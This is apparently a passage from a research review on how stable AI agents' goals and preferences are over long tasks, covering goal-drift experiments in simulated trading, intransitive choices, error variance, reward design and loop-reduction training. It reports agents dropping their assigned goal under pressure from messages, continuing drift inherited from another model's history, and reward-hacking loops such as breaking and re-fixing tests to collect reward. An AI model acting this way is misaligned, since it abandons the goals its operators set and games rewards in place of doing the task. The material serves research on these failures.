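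Small scores mean little, because the researchers gave a zero to any run that beat its baseline before averaging. If two runs with baselines of 80% invested 90% and 70% of their budgets correctly, their scores would average 0.05, even though their average performance matched the baseline.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and more through inaction than through action, but the amount of drift varied widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens of history, it kept only a few of its old stocks.

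At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was and had a language model classify the answer. In the runs that combined the change of goal with outside pressure, the answers matched the trades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. An agent that had merely forgotten to sell some stocks would still have named the right goal, so clumsy trading can't explain all of the drift. But the answers and the trades both depended on the same history, so a model inclined to continue whatever its history contains might do so in its answer too.

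Two further tests suggest that this explains much of the drift. In one, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single word-piece. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. In the other, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of these replies. The models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Arike and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly copying patterns from their history.

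This kind of drift is almost the opposite of thrashing. The agents that failed had done the same thing for dozens of steps and kept doing it when the task required them to change. Training an agent to continue whatever it had started might reduce thrashing but make this failure more common.

The researchers also ran a test in which the goal stayed the same for 30 steps while the agent received news of rivals' success and complaints from investors. None of these messages told it to change its goal. When the agent was simply told its goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was to make a profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was to lower emissions. Telling the agent that this was its one and only goal greatly reduced the drift.

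Appeals to helpfulness, such as an email about pensioners who needed better returns, worked better than blunt demands. An agent that always wanted to help everyone who wrote to it would behave the same way. The messages also gave the agent new information about what people wanted, so the changes in its behavior don't clearly count as preference reversals.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a score that an agent can bring back to zero by correcting itself:

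drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − W)/T,

where G is the money in stocks that fit the goal, W is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models stayed at or very near zero, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before.

The researchers then gave each newer model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

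Recovery was harder when the history included a change of goal. GPT-4o mini minimised emissions for 32 steps, then ran for ten more after the goal had changed to maximising profits, before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others identified the new goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but didn't sell the stocks already held.

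The score counts keeping the wrong inherited stocks as drift, even if every new purchase is right. Suppose an agent inherits $90 million of the wrong stocks and buys $10 million of the right ones in each of nine quarters. If prices stay the same, it ends up with $90 million of each and a score of 0.5. An agent that had switched to the wrong goal would have kept buying the wrong stocks, so the more natural explanation is that this agent had the right goal but did not finish carrying it out. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

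A model that takes over partway through a run has made no earlier decisions to reverse, so its drift must come from how it responds to the history. A model could respond the same way to a history it produced itself. One lapse would then make the next more likely, much as each repetition in the reasoning loops made further repetition more likely. This could happen even if the model would still rank the options the same way when given a history without lapses.

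To test how models respond to their own histories, Menon and colleagues had each one maximise profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profits when they should have switched too. They may not have detected the new goal, or may have given more weight to their earlier actions.

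The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the researchers told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while other messages and patients' deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered much more often there than in the trading simulation. The researchers suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. In the emergency room, though, an agent that moves a dying patient forward may be acting on a value it had from the start rather than on a changed goal.

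### Choices that no single ranking explains

An agent might keep its assigned goal but still have unsettled preferences about what the goal leaves open, such as which of two working designs to use. Studies of repeated choices address these preferences more directly. They rely on the distinction between a model that applies one ranking unreliably and a model that has several rankings.

Suppose a model, across many prompts, picks design A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 50% of the time. These rates are odd, even though they don't form a cycle. If each design had a fixed score, and the model's choices varied only because of independent noise in judging each one, A's lead over C would be the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. A larger lead should be easier to detect, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model,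 a standard version of this idea, multiplies the odds (7/3 × 8/2 ≈ 9.3), which gives about 90%.

The general rule is strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The example breaks this rule, but a model that uses three different rankings could produce exactly these numbers:

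| Ranking, best to worst | Share of prompts | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, A | 30% | No | Yes | No |
| C, A, B | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| All prompts | 100% | 70% | 80% | 50% |

Each ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined. Voting theorists have long known that consistent voters can produce inconsistent majorities in the same way.

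*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on every pair from sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and subject, the choices violated transitivity more than a single ranking with independent noise would allow. The excess remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

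A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. But breaking the rule doesn't prove that an AI model has several rankings. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess of violations on half-lives, yet the statistical model needed only one ranking to fit those choices. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out noise that affects several items together.

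Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in its main one, presumably because it was unsure how big Denver is. An agent that is unsure which of two designs is faster could likewise alternate between them while always preferring the faster one.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for the idea of several rankings. They had five models judge which of two acts was morally worse, using violations of seven principles such as loyalty, fairness and physical care. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. They took the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated samples.

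Their test for a mixture of rankings allows more patterns of choices than strong stochastic transitivity does, but it still rules some out. In the example above, A loses to B in 30% of prompts and B loses to C in 20%, so A beats B and B beats C in at least 50%. In all of those prompts, a consistent ranking must put A above C. If the model picked A over C only 40% of the time, no mixture of rankings could explain it.

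Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture. A single ranking fitted 36 sets if the model had to follow it at least half the time on each pair, but only 8 if the threshold was 90%. A set can fit either a mixture or a single ranking without fitting the other. For example, rates of 60%, 60% and 40% fit a mixture but no single ranking, while rates of 100%, 100% and 50% fit a single loosely followed ranking but no mixture.

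The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one, and a mixture of rankings can do that without fitting the choices exactly. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit across all 21 pairs in a set. They also used different models and turned reasoning off.

Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok's ranking of physical harm changed from the worst violation to the second least bad. Such effects could matter in a long task, because a summary of the history may list two designs in a different order from the original record. Averaging each model's 12 sets made four of the five models appear to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

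In both studies, the model made each choice in a separate prompt, with no record of its other choices. The results therefore show how consistent the model is across runs, but not within a run. For example, two models that each pick A over B in 70% of separate prompts would get the same results in these studies, even if they behave differently during a task. A model that settles on a ranking at the start of each run and keeps to it never switches, while one that chooses afresh at each of ten decisions in a run switches about 3.8 times on average (9 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

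### Errors that vary between attempts

A third line of research examines whether models fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same questions and coding tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance.

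For coding tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose a task has four tests. One agent always passes the first two and fails the others. Another passes each test in half its attempts. Both pass half the tests on average, so both have an error of 0.5. The first agent's results never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a bias² of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

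For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises as an agent improves. If an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p. An agent that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time therefore sees its error-incoherence rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Its failures are rarer, but they look more random because it usually succeeds.

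The main finding is that errors were more inconsistent when models reasoned longer or took more actions, across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The researchers point out that difficulty could explain this, because models reason longer on harder questions. They therefore split the attempts at each question or task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar average scores.

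Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but critics suggest that the questions could still cause longer attempts to end in more varied answers, regardless of the model. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. To show that length itself makes errors less consistent, researchers would have to vary it experimentally. When Hägele and colleagues increased models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

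Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed about the same or fell with size, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers took as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

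In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's term "incoherence" suggests much more than it measures. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that a small network doesn't have the wrong goal just because it lacks the ability to hit the target, and that in most of the comparisons by size, coherence stayed the same or increased. He accepts that the paper could fairly have reported a result about length.

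The first objection matters especially for long tasks. An agent that thrashed until the step limit and failed every test in every run would have an error-incoherence of zero. An agent that chose a design at random in each run and implemented it competently could have a much higher error-incoherence if one of the designs failed some tests.

The researchers conceded part of this. One replied to RobertM's post that "coherence" had caused confusion and that the paper measured something closer to how consistent errors are across samples. The paper did not study whether the errors within a single transcript are related. Another researcher, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for a hastily written blog post about the research, which the team then revised. He defended the paper, calling the finding on length extremely robust and the relationship with model size complex. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues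 describes that relationship as inconsistent.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that if variance dominates a model's errors, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. The measurements support the claim about copies better than the claim about time, because they compare the results of separate attempts, which can differ even if the agent pursued a single aim throughout each one.

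### Measuring preferences within a run

Only the drift studies follow the same agent through a run, and the test with pressure but no change of goal comes closest to measuring stability within a run. The newer models' near-zero drift over 30 steps is good evidence that they can keep an explicit goal when other people want something else, but it provides little evidence about choices that the instructions leave open. A coding agent is most likely to alternate between designs when its instructions don't determine which one is better.

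Researchers could measure whether an agent's preferences change during a task by giving a coding agent a long task that includes several functions for removing duplicates, and accepting either a design that saves memory or one that preserves order. At steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, they would copy the run and ask the copy to choose a design for a function it hasn't started, so that it has no finished work to protect. They would sample each choice 200 times, present the designs in both orders, and supply the same facts each time. They would then discard the copies so that the questions couldn't influence the original run.

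Three models that each choose A in 70% of separate prompts could give very different results. The table shows how often each might choose A in two of its runs:

| How the model chooses | Run 1, step 10 | Run 1, step 40 | Run 2, step 10 | Run 2, step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| By one ranking per run | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By a ranking that changes during the run | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

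Only the last model's preferences reverse. The first model might switch designs just as often, but its underlying tendency stays the same. With 200 samples at each step, the standard error of the difference between two steps is at most √(2 × 0.25/200), or 5 percentage points. The experiment could therefore detect a shift of somewhat more than 10 points within a run.

In a second set of copies, researchers could remove the record of the agent's earlier choices to test whether a preference depends on it, as described earlier. They could also insert choices from another run, as in the drift studies, to see whether the model adopts them.

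The original runs would show whether changes in preference lead to undone work. If the share of copies choosing A fell from 90% to 20% shortly before the agent deleted a finished version of A, a change of preference would be a plausible cause. If the share stayed at 90%, the researchers should look for a mistake or a missing record instead.

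## When a reward makes loops costly

Training can correct reversals, loops and undone work only to the extent that they lower the reward. How much they lower it depends on how developers design the reward, and under some common designs they don't lower it at all.

### The price of a late success

Suppose an agent must complete 20 subgoals that take one step each. A direct run takes 20 steps. In a looping run, the agent undoes its latest subgoal and completes it again 35 times, which adds 70 steps and brings the total to 90. If the reward is 1 for finishing within 100 steps, both runs earn 1, so training does not favour either.

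A discount reduces the reward for success with every step the agent takes, including steps spent in loops. The developers choose a number γ, usually slightly below 1, and multiply the reward by it once per step, so a reward of 1 for success after T steps becomes γ^T.

| Discount per step, γ | Success after 20 steps | Success after 90 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
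| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

A discount penalizes every step equally, whether the agent runs the tests or deletes a good function. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a hasty approach that takes 20 steps and succeeds 60% of the time is worth 0.49 on average, while a careful approach that takes 90 steps and always succeeds is worth only 0.40. Steep discounts also work badly for long tasks, since at 0.99, success after 500 steps is worth less than 0.01.

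In *Tracking the Moving Frontier*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a discount factor of 0.95 to train agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They applied it only to the part of the training signal that scores individual steps, while the part that scores the whole run didn't depend on the run's length. This mild discount made little difference to success on the shopping task. Agents succeeded 67.9% of the time with it, 67.3% with no discount and 63.1% with a discount factor of 0.7. The researchers didn't measure loops, and a limit of 15 steps left little room for them.

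One of their household runs contains a detour that a score for the whole run would not show. The agent had to put a cool apple in the microwave. It visited the closed fridge twice without opening it, then found an apple already in the microwave. It took the apple out, heated it, cooled it in the fridge and went back to the microwave. This took 12 of the 50 permitted steps.

Without a discount or other time penalty, a slow success gets the same reward as a quick one unless it runs into a step limit. With a limit of 80 steps, the looping run in the example would get no reward. When an agent's runs vary in length, the effect of the limit depends on how often the agent reaches it. In the earlier model of self-undoing, an agent that undoes its work on a fifth of its steps needs about 33 steps to complete 20 subgoals. A limit of 60 steps would stop fewer than 1% of its runs, while a limit of 30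 would stop about half. Developers who raise the limit to give agents enough time for long tasks may therefore remove the only penalty for looping.

### Scoring runs against each other

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each run against other attempts at the same task, much as the developers of *SWE-Master* did. A run's score, called its advantage, is

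A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

With an outcome reward, every successful run in a group gets the same advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that this advantage equals √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ is the number of failures and n⁺ the number of successes. If six of eight runs succeed, each success gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73, however direct or roundabout the run was.

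Training can still discourage loops if they cause failures. Suppose four of the eight runs contain loops, and two of those four fail while all the direct runs succeed. The looping runs have a total advantage of 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73 = −2.3, and the direct runs have 4 × 0.58 = 2.3, so training should make looping less common. But if one looping run and one direct run fail, both totals are zero, and training has no overall tendency to reduce looping, even if the looping runs took four times as long.

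When all eight runs in a group succeed, every advantage is zero and the loops go unpenalised. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that an agent that succeeds with probability p produces such a group with probability p^G, where G is the number of runs. With eight runs, that probability is 0.4% if the agent succeeds half the time, 43% if it succeeds 90% of the time and 92% if it succeeds 99% of the time. Training therefore penalises loops less often as the agent becomes more reliable, even if it still loops.

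Some versions of GRPO also divide each run's contribution by its length. If every step produces the same amount of text, each step of a 90-step success gets only 22% of the weight of a step in a 20-step success. This slightly favours direct runs when the group also contains failures. But it also spreads the penalty for a long failed run over more steps, so an agent that loops until the limit is penalised less for each step. When every run in the group succeeds, the advantages are all zero, so dividing by length has no effect.

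Developers can give successful runs different rewards by subtracting a penalty for each step. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per step, and a group contains three direct successes and one looping success. Their rewards are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.55, which give advantages of 0.58 for each direct run and −1.73 for the looping one. Without the penalty, a failed run grouped with three successes would also get −1.73. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct run can get a negative advantage when developers add other rewards to the correctness reward.

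Cutting the charge to 0.0005 would leave the advantages unchanged, because the differences between the rewards and σ would both shrink tenfold. When every run succeeds, even a tiny charge means that length alone determines the advantages. A run that took longer because the agent tested its work carefully would also get a negative advantage.

### When only the final state matters

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell work out what an outcome reward requires of an agent's choices. Their agent sees the complete state of its surroundings and knows exactly what each action will do. It makes a fixed number of choices, and only the final state has value.

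Suppose that, at a given time, the agent could move to either X or Y from two different states, and it chooses X from one and Y from the other. If its policy is optimal, X must lead to a final state at least as good as the one Y leads to, and vice versa, so the two final states must be equally valuable.

If these equalities link every final state in a chain, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value, in which case nothing the agent does matters. The theorem is that policies of this kind, and no others, are optimal only in that trivial case. For example, suppose an agent could reach any state at every step but always stays where it is. Its policy would be optimal only if all states had the same value.

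For the agent that removes duplicate records, the final state is the code it submits. Suppose it always finishes whichever design it finds half written, although it has time to complete either. This policy can be optimal only if designs A and B are equally valuable, as they are when the tests accept both. If the tests reject A, the agent fails whenever it finds A half written, and training can correct those failures.

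But the theorem doesn't rule out detours. Suppose switching designs takes one step, and the agent alternates between A and B for nine steps before choosing B at the tenth. It ends with B whichever design it had along the way, so its choices don't show an inconsistent preference between final states. If B is the best result, this policy is optimal. The loop would matter only if it removed an option, such as by leaving too few steps to finish B.

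Wentworth and Lorell emphasise that their result requires the agent to receive no reward before the end. If an observer may assign any rewards to earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, such as one that rewards whatever the policy does. The requirement partly supports the view that long tasks select for coherence, because a long task rewarded only for its outcome has many steps with no reward of their own. They also expect the result to extend to nearly optimal agents, which could choose inconsistently only between outcomes of nearly equal value.

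One commenter on the post objected that the theorem assumes the agent assigns values to outcomes, which coherence theorems normally try to derive. Another pointed out that the theorem is trivial if no two paths ever lead to the same state. This is a problem for language models because each output makes the prompt longer. If the state is the whole prompt and the history is never compressed, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and any sequence of choices counts as coherent. If the state is instead the files in the repository, different paths can lead to the same state, but the agent's choices could then depend on history that the state leaves out, and the theorem doesn't cover such agents.

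### A local check on an agent's values

Many agents in classical reinforcement learning choose actions by estimating how good each resulting state is. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a condition that these estimates must meet, using a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99. On each turn the player picks one of four operations, and only the final number earns points. From 23, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. If V(n, t) is the best final score the player can reach from number n at time t, then

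V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}.

You can check a stored table, or cache, of these values a few entries at a time. If V(23, 5) is 80 but the best of the other four values is 70, at least one entry must be wrong. The check doesn't require knowing which final numbers the player wants, because the points enter the table only at the end.

The post concludes that an agent whose values fail this check doesn't maximise any score over final states. This is slightly too strong. Adding 1 to every value at time 6 would break the equation without changing how the agent ranks its options, so it would make the same choices. A failed check shows that the estimates are wrong, but the agent may still act well.

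The condition is a special case of the Bellman equation, which for an agent with certain knowledge of what its actions will do is

V(s) = max{r + γV(s′)}.

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, r is the reward for moving there, and the maximum is over the available actions. In the number game, r is zero until the end and γ is 1.

Under the equation, an agent that leaves s and returns k steps later without earning anything can get at most γ^k·V(s). When the discount factor γ is below 1 and V(s) is positive, this is less than V(s), so the loop is a mistake. When γ is 1, the two are equal, so an agent could go round forever, choosing an action with the highest value each time, and never collect the reward. The number game avoids this because it has a last turn, when the player can no longer put off reaching the best number.

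### Rewards that pay for loops

Some rewards let an agent earn more by going in loops. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal.

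Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Every move earns −1, except the move to the goal, which earns 100. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 for each forward move between positions. Each of these moves now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. With no discount, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than the 3 × 2 + 100 = 106 it would get by going straight to the goal.

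A step limit wouldn't prevent the looping, because the agent would do best to go back and forth until it had just enough steps left to reach the goal. A steep enough discount can prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103. With a factor of 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106.

An agent can also get more reward by undoing its own work. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of a cleaning agent that is rewarded each time it sweeps up trash, and so might dump the trash out to sweep it up again. A coding agent could do something similar if it received 0.05 each time a failing test started to pass. In the example with 20 subgoals, suppose each subgoal makes one test pass. The direct run would receive 1 for success and 1 for the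 tests. The looping run would receive a further 1.75 for the 35 times it broke and repaired a test.

If the bicycle agent has learned to maximise its reward, it is pursuing the same thing throughout, even though heading towards the goal and then away from it looks like a preference reversal. Each circle brings it more reward, so a more stable preference for that reward would make it circle more reliably. The same could be true of a coding agent that keeps breaking and repairing a test. Before treating a loop as evidence of unstable preferences, researchers should therefore check whether training rewarded it.

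### Rewards that neither pay nor charge for loops

Developers who want to reward progress can avoid paying for loops by charging for lost progress at the same rate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this in general. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

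F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward could change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

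In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything. The method removes the gain from the loop and restores its original penalty, which is zero if the original reward was an undiscounted outcome reward.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that collect evidence from a series of images. After every action, a program checks which subgoals the agent has supported with valid evidence. The potential is roughly the share of subgoals that pass this check, and the reward for each action is the change in potential, minus a penalty for errors. An agent that loses a piece of evidence and then recovers it gains no net reward.

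The paper calls a progress reward loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of changes that ends at the level of progress where it began. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress x to progress y, where both lie between 0 and 1. The theorem states that F is loop-neutral exactly when

F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some function h. One direction is easy, because these differences cancel around any loop. For the other, suppose F is loop-neutral and define h(x) as F(0, x). The proof then needs only three loops:

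- Staying at 0 must earn nothing, so F(0, 0) = 0 and therefore h(0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back must earn nothing, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must earn nothing, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which rearranges to the formula.

A reward that isn't loop-neutral can penalize loops, so the paper's claim that any such reward encourages the agent to repeat some loop isn't quite right. If developers start with a loop-neutral reward and subtract 0.01 at every step, a ten-step loop lowers the agent's total reward by 0.1, and no loop raises it. Developers who want to discourage loops, and have no discount or tight step limit, need a reward that isn't loop-neutral.

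Rewarding the level of progress at every step, instead of the change in progress, encourages delay. Suppose a task has five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and the agent has 32 actions, the limit in *ViStep-RL*. An agent that completed the first four subgoals at once and then did nothing useful would earn 0.8 × 32 = 25.6. One that progressed steadily and answered at the last step would earn 16.5. If the reward were the change in progress, the first agent would earn 0.8 and the second would earn 1.

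*ViStep-RL* can discourage some loops even though its progress reward is neutral, because it scores each action separately. An action that loses verified evidence gets a negative score, so training makes it less likely, even if a later action recovers the evidence. A repeated search that changes nothing and causes no error gets a score of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

Scoring actions separately could also discourage justified backtracking. Suppose design A meets most of a task's requirements but exceeds the memory limit, and the agent must delete it to make room for design B. The deletion gets a negative score because it loses progress, even though it increases the reward for the whole run.

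## Whether training reduces loops, and what it changes

Training that targets loops directly can remove most of them. Rewarding only success has had mixed results, and in some experiments it made agents more repetitive. Fewer loops don't necessarily mean more stable preferences, so what the agents learned also matters.

### Pairing a loop with the step that ended it

The most detailed evidence comes from DeLoop, a training method that Chen and colleagues tested mainly on CodeGym. CodeGym turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. A loop here is a repeated call that gets the same result. In their standard setting, the harness compressed the agent's history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens (word-pieces). It kept the instructions and the six latest messages and had the model summarise the rest.

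Compressing the history increased looping. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% with the standard compression, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Only the history differed, which again suggests that lost information contributes to looping. In 25.2% of the runs with standard compression, the agent repeated a call that its history still contained word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised.

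DeLoop turns these loops into training data. When an agent loops and later escapes, the method pairs the looping action with the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call. In the run where the agent kept searching for an unvisited server, the repeated search is the rejected action, and the later call that marks the server as visited is the chosen one. Training presents both as possible continuations of the history just before the repeated search. The method creates pairs regardless of whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

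The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β·(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the chosen action since training began, Δ⁻ is the same change for the rejected action, and β, set to 0.05, scales the difference between them. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. By the end, the average log-probability had fallen by 7.1 for the chosen action and by 92.0 for the rejected one, which was the loop. The term inside σ was then 0.05 × 84.9 ≈ 4.2, which gives a loss of about 0.01.

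Training had to contrast the two actions, since a model that only imitated the escapes still looped in 37.7% of runs. With the full method, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs, and its average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7. But its success rate hardly changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%.

### When fewer loops bring more success

Larger models gained more. On Qwen3-32B, DeLoop cut the share of runs with loops from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%. On Qwen3-14B, that share fell from 42.9% to 12.3% and success rose from 45.1% to 52.3%.

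A simple calculation suggests how much of the failure in looping runs the loops caused. On a separate set of tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 84.9% of its looping runs and 67.7% of the others, a gap of 17.2 percentage points. If loops caused the whole gap, cutting the loop rate by 51.2 points should have raised success by 0.512 × 17.2, or 8.8 points. The actual gain was 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, the gap was 23.1 points and the loop rate fell by 30.6 points, so the predicted gain was 7.1 points. The actual gain was 7.2 points.

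The close match for the 14B model may be luck, since it rests on one evaluation of the trained model on 300 tasks, with a standard error of about 3 points. But the contrast between the models makes sense, because removing a loop helps only if the agent can make good use of the steps it saves. Many of the tasks on which the 8B model looped were probably too hard for it anyway, so without the loops it just failed sooner. DeLoop recovered 7.1 of the 9.0 points of success that the 32B model had lost to compression, but only 0.8 of the 6.6 points that the 8B model had lost.

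Other experiments on the 8B model also separate looping from success:

| Version of Qwen3-8B, with compression | Runs with loops | Success | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Untrained, temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with a higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 |
| Trained only on pairs from other environments | 55.3% | 31.3% | 15.1 |

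The version that almost never looped had the lowest success rate, because it gave up or answered after one or two steps. The most successful version looped nearly as often as the untrained model. Some of these differences in success may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that looping was the main limit on this model's success.

### Charging for repetition

Developers can also penalise loops during reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues penalised every looping step, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 15.0%, and its success rate was 24.7%. A single loop-based reward at the end of each run, which did not identify the steps at fault, reduced the loop rate only to 47.3%.

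Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalised steps whose result the agent had already seen in the same run, whatever action produced it. If a run contains L observations and D of them repeat an earlier one, the total penalty is

γ × D = γ × (L − number of distinct observations).

The penalty for each repeated observation, γ, was 1/40 of the reward for success, so 20 repeats cancelled half of that reward. Unlike the progress rewards that cancel out over a loop, this penalty lowers the agent's total reward each time it goes around. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and one of 1/100 gave no benefit.

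The rule also penalizes some reasonable attempts. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, every impossible action returns the message "Nothing happens." If an agent tries three different impossible actions, the rule penalizes the second and third, even though the agent hasn't repeated an action. The researchers argue that the penalty teaches the agent which actions are possible.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld with the same settings and random seed, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, they tested both on 128 runs in rooms that had appeared in training and 128 in rooms that hadn't:

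| Measure | Seen rooms, no penalty | Seen rooms, penalty | Unseen rooms, no penalty | Unseen rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
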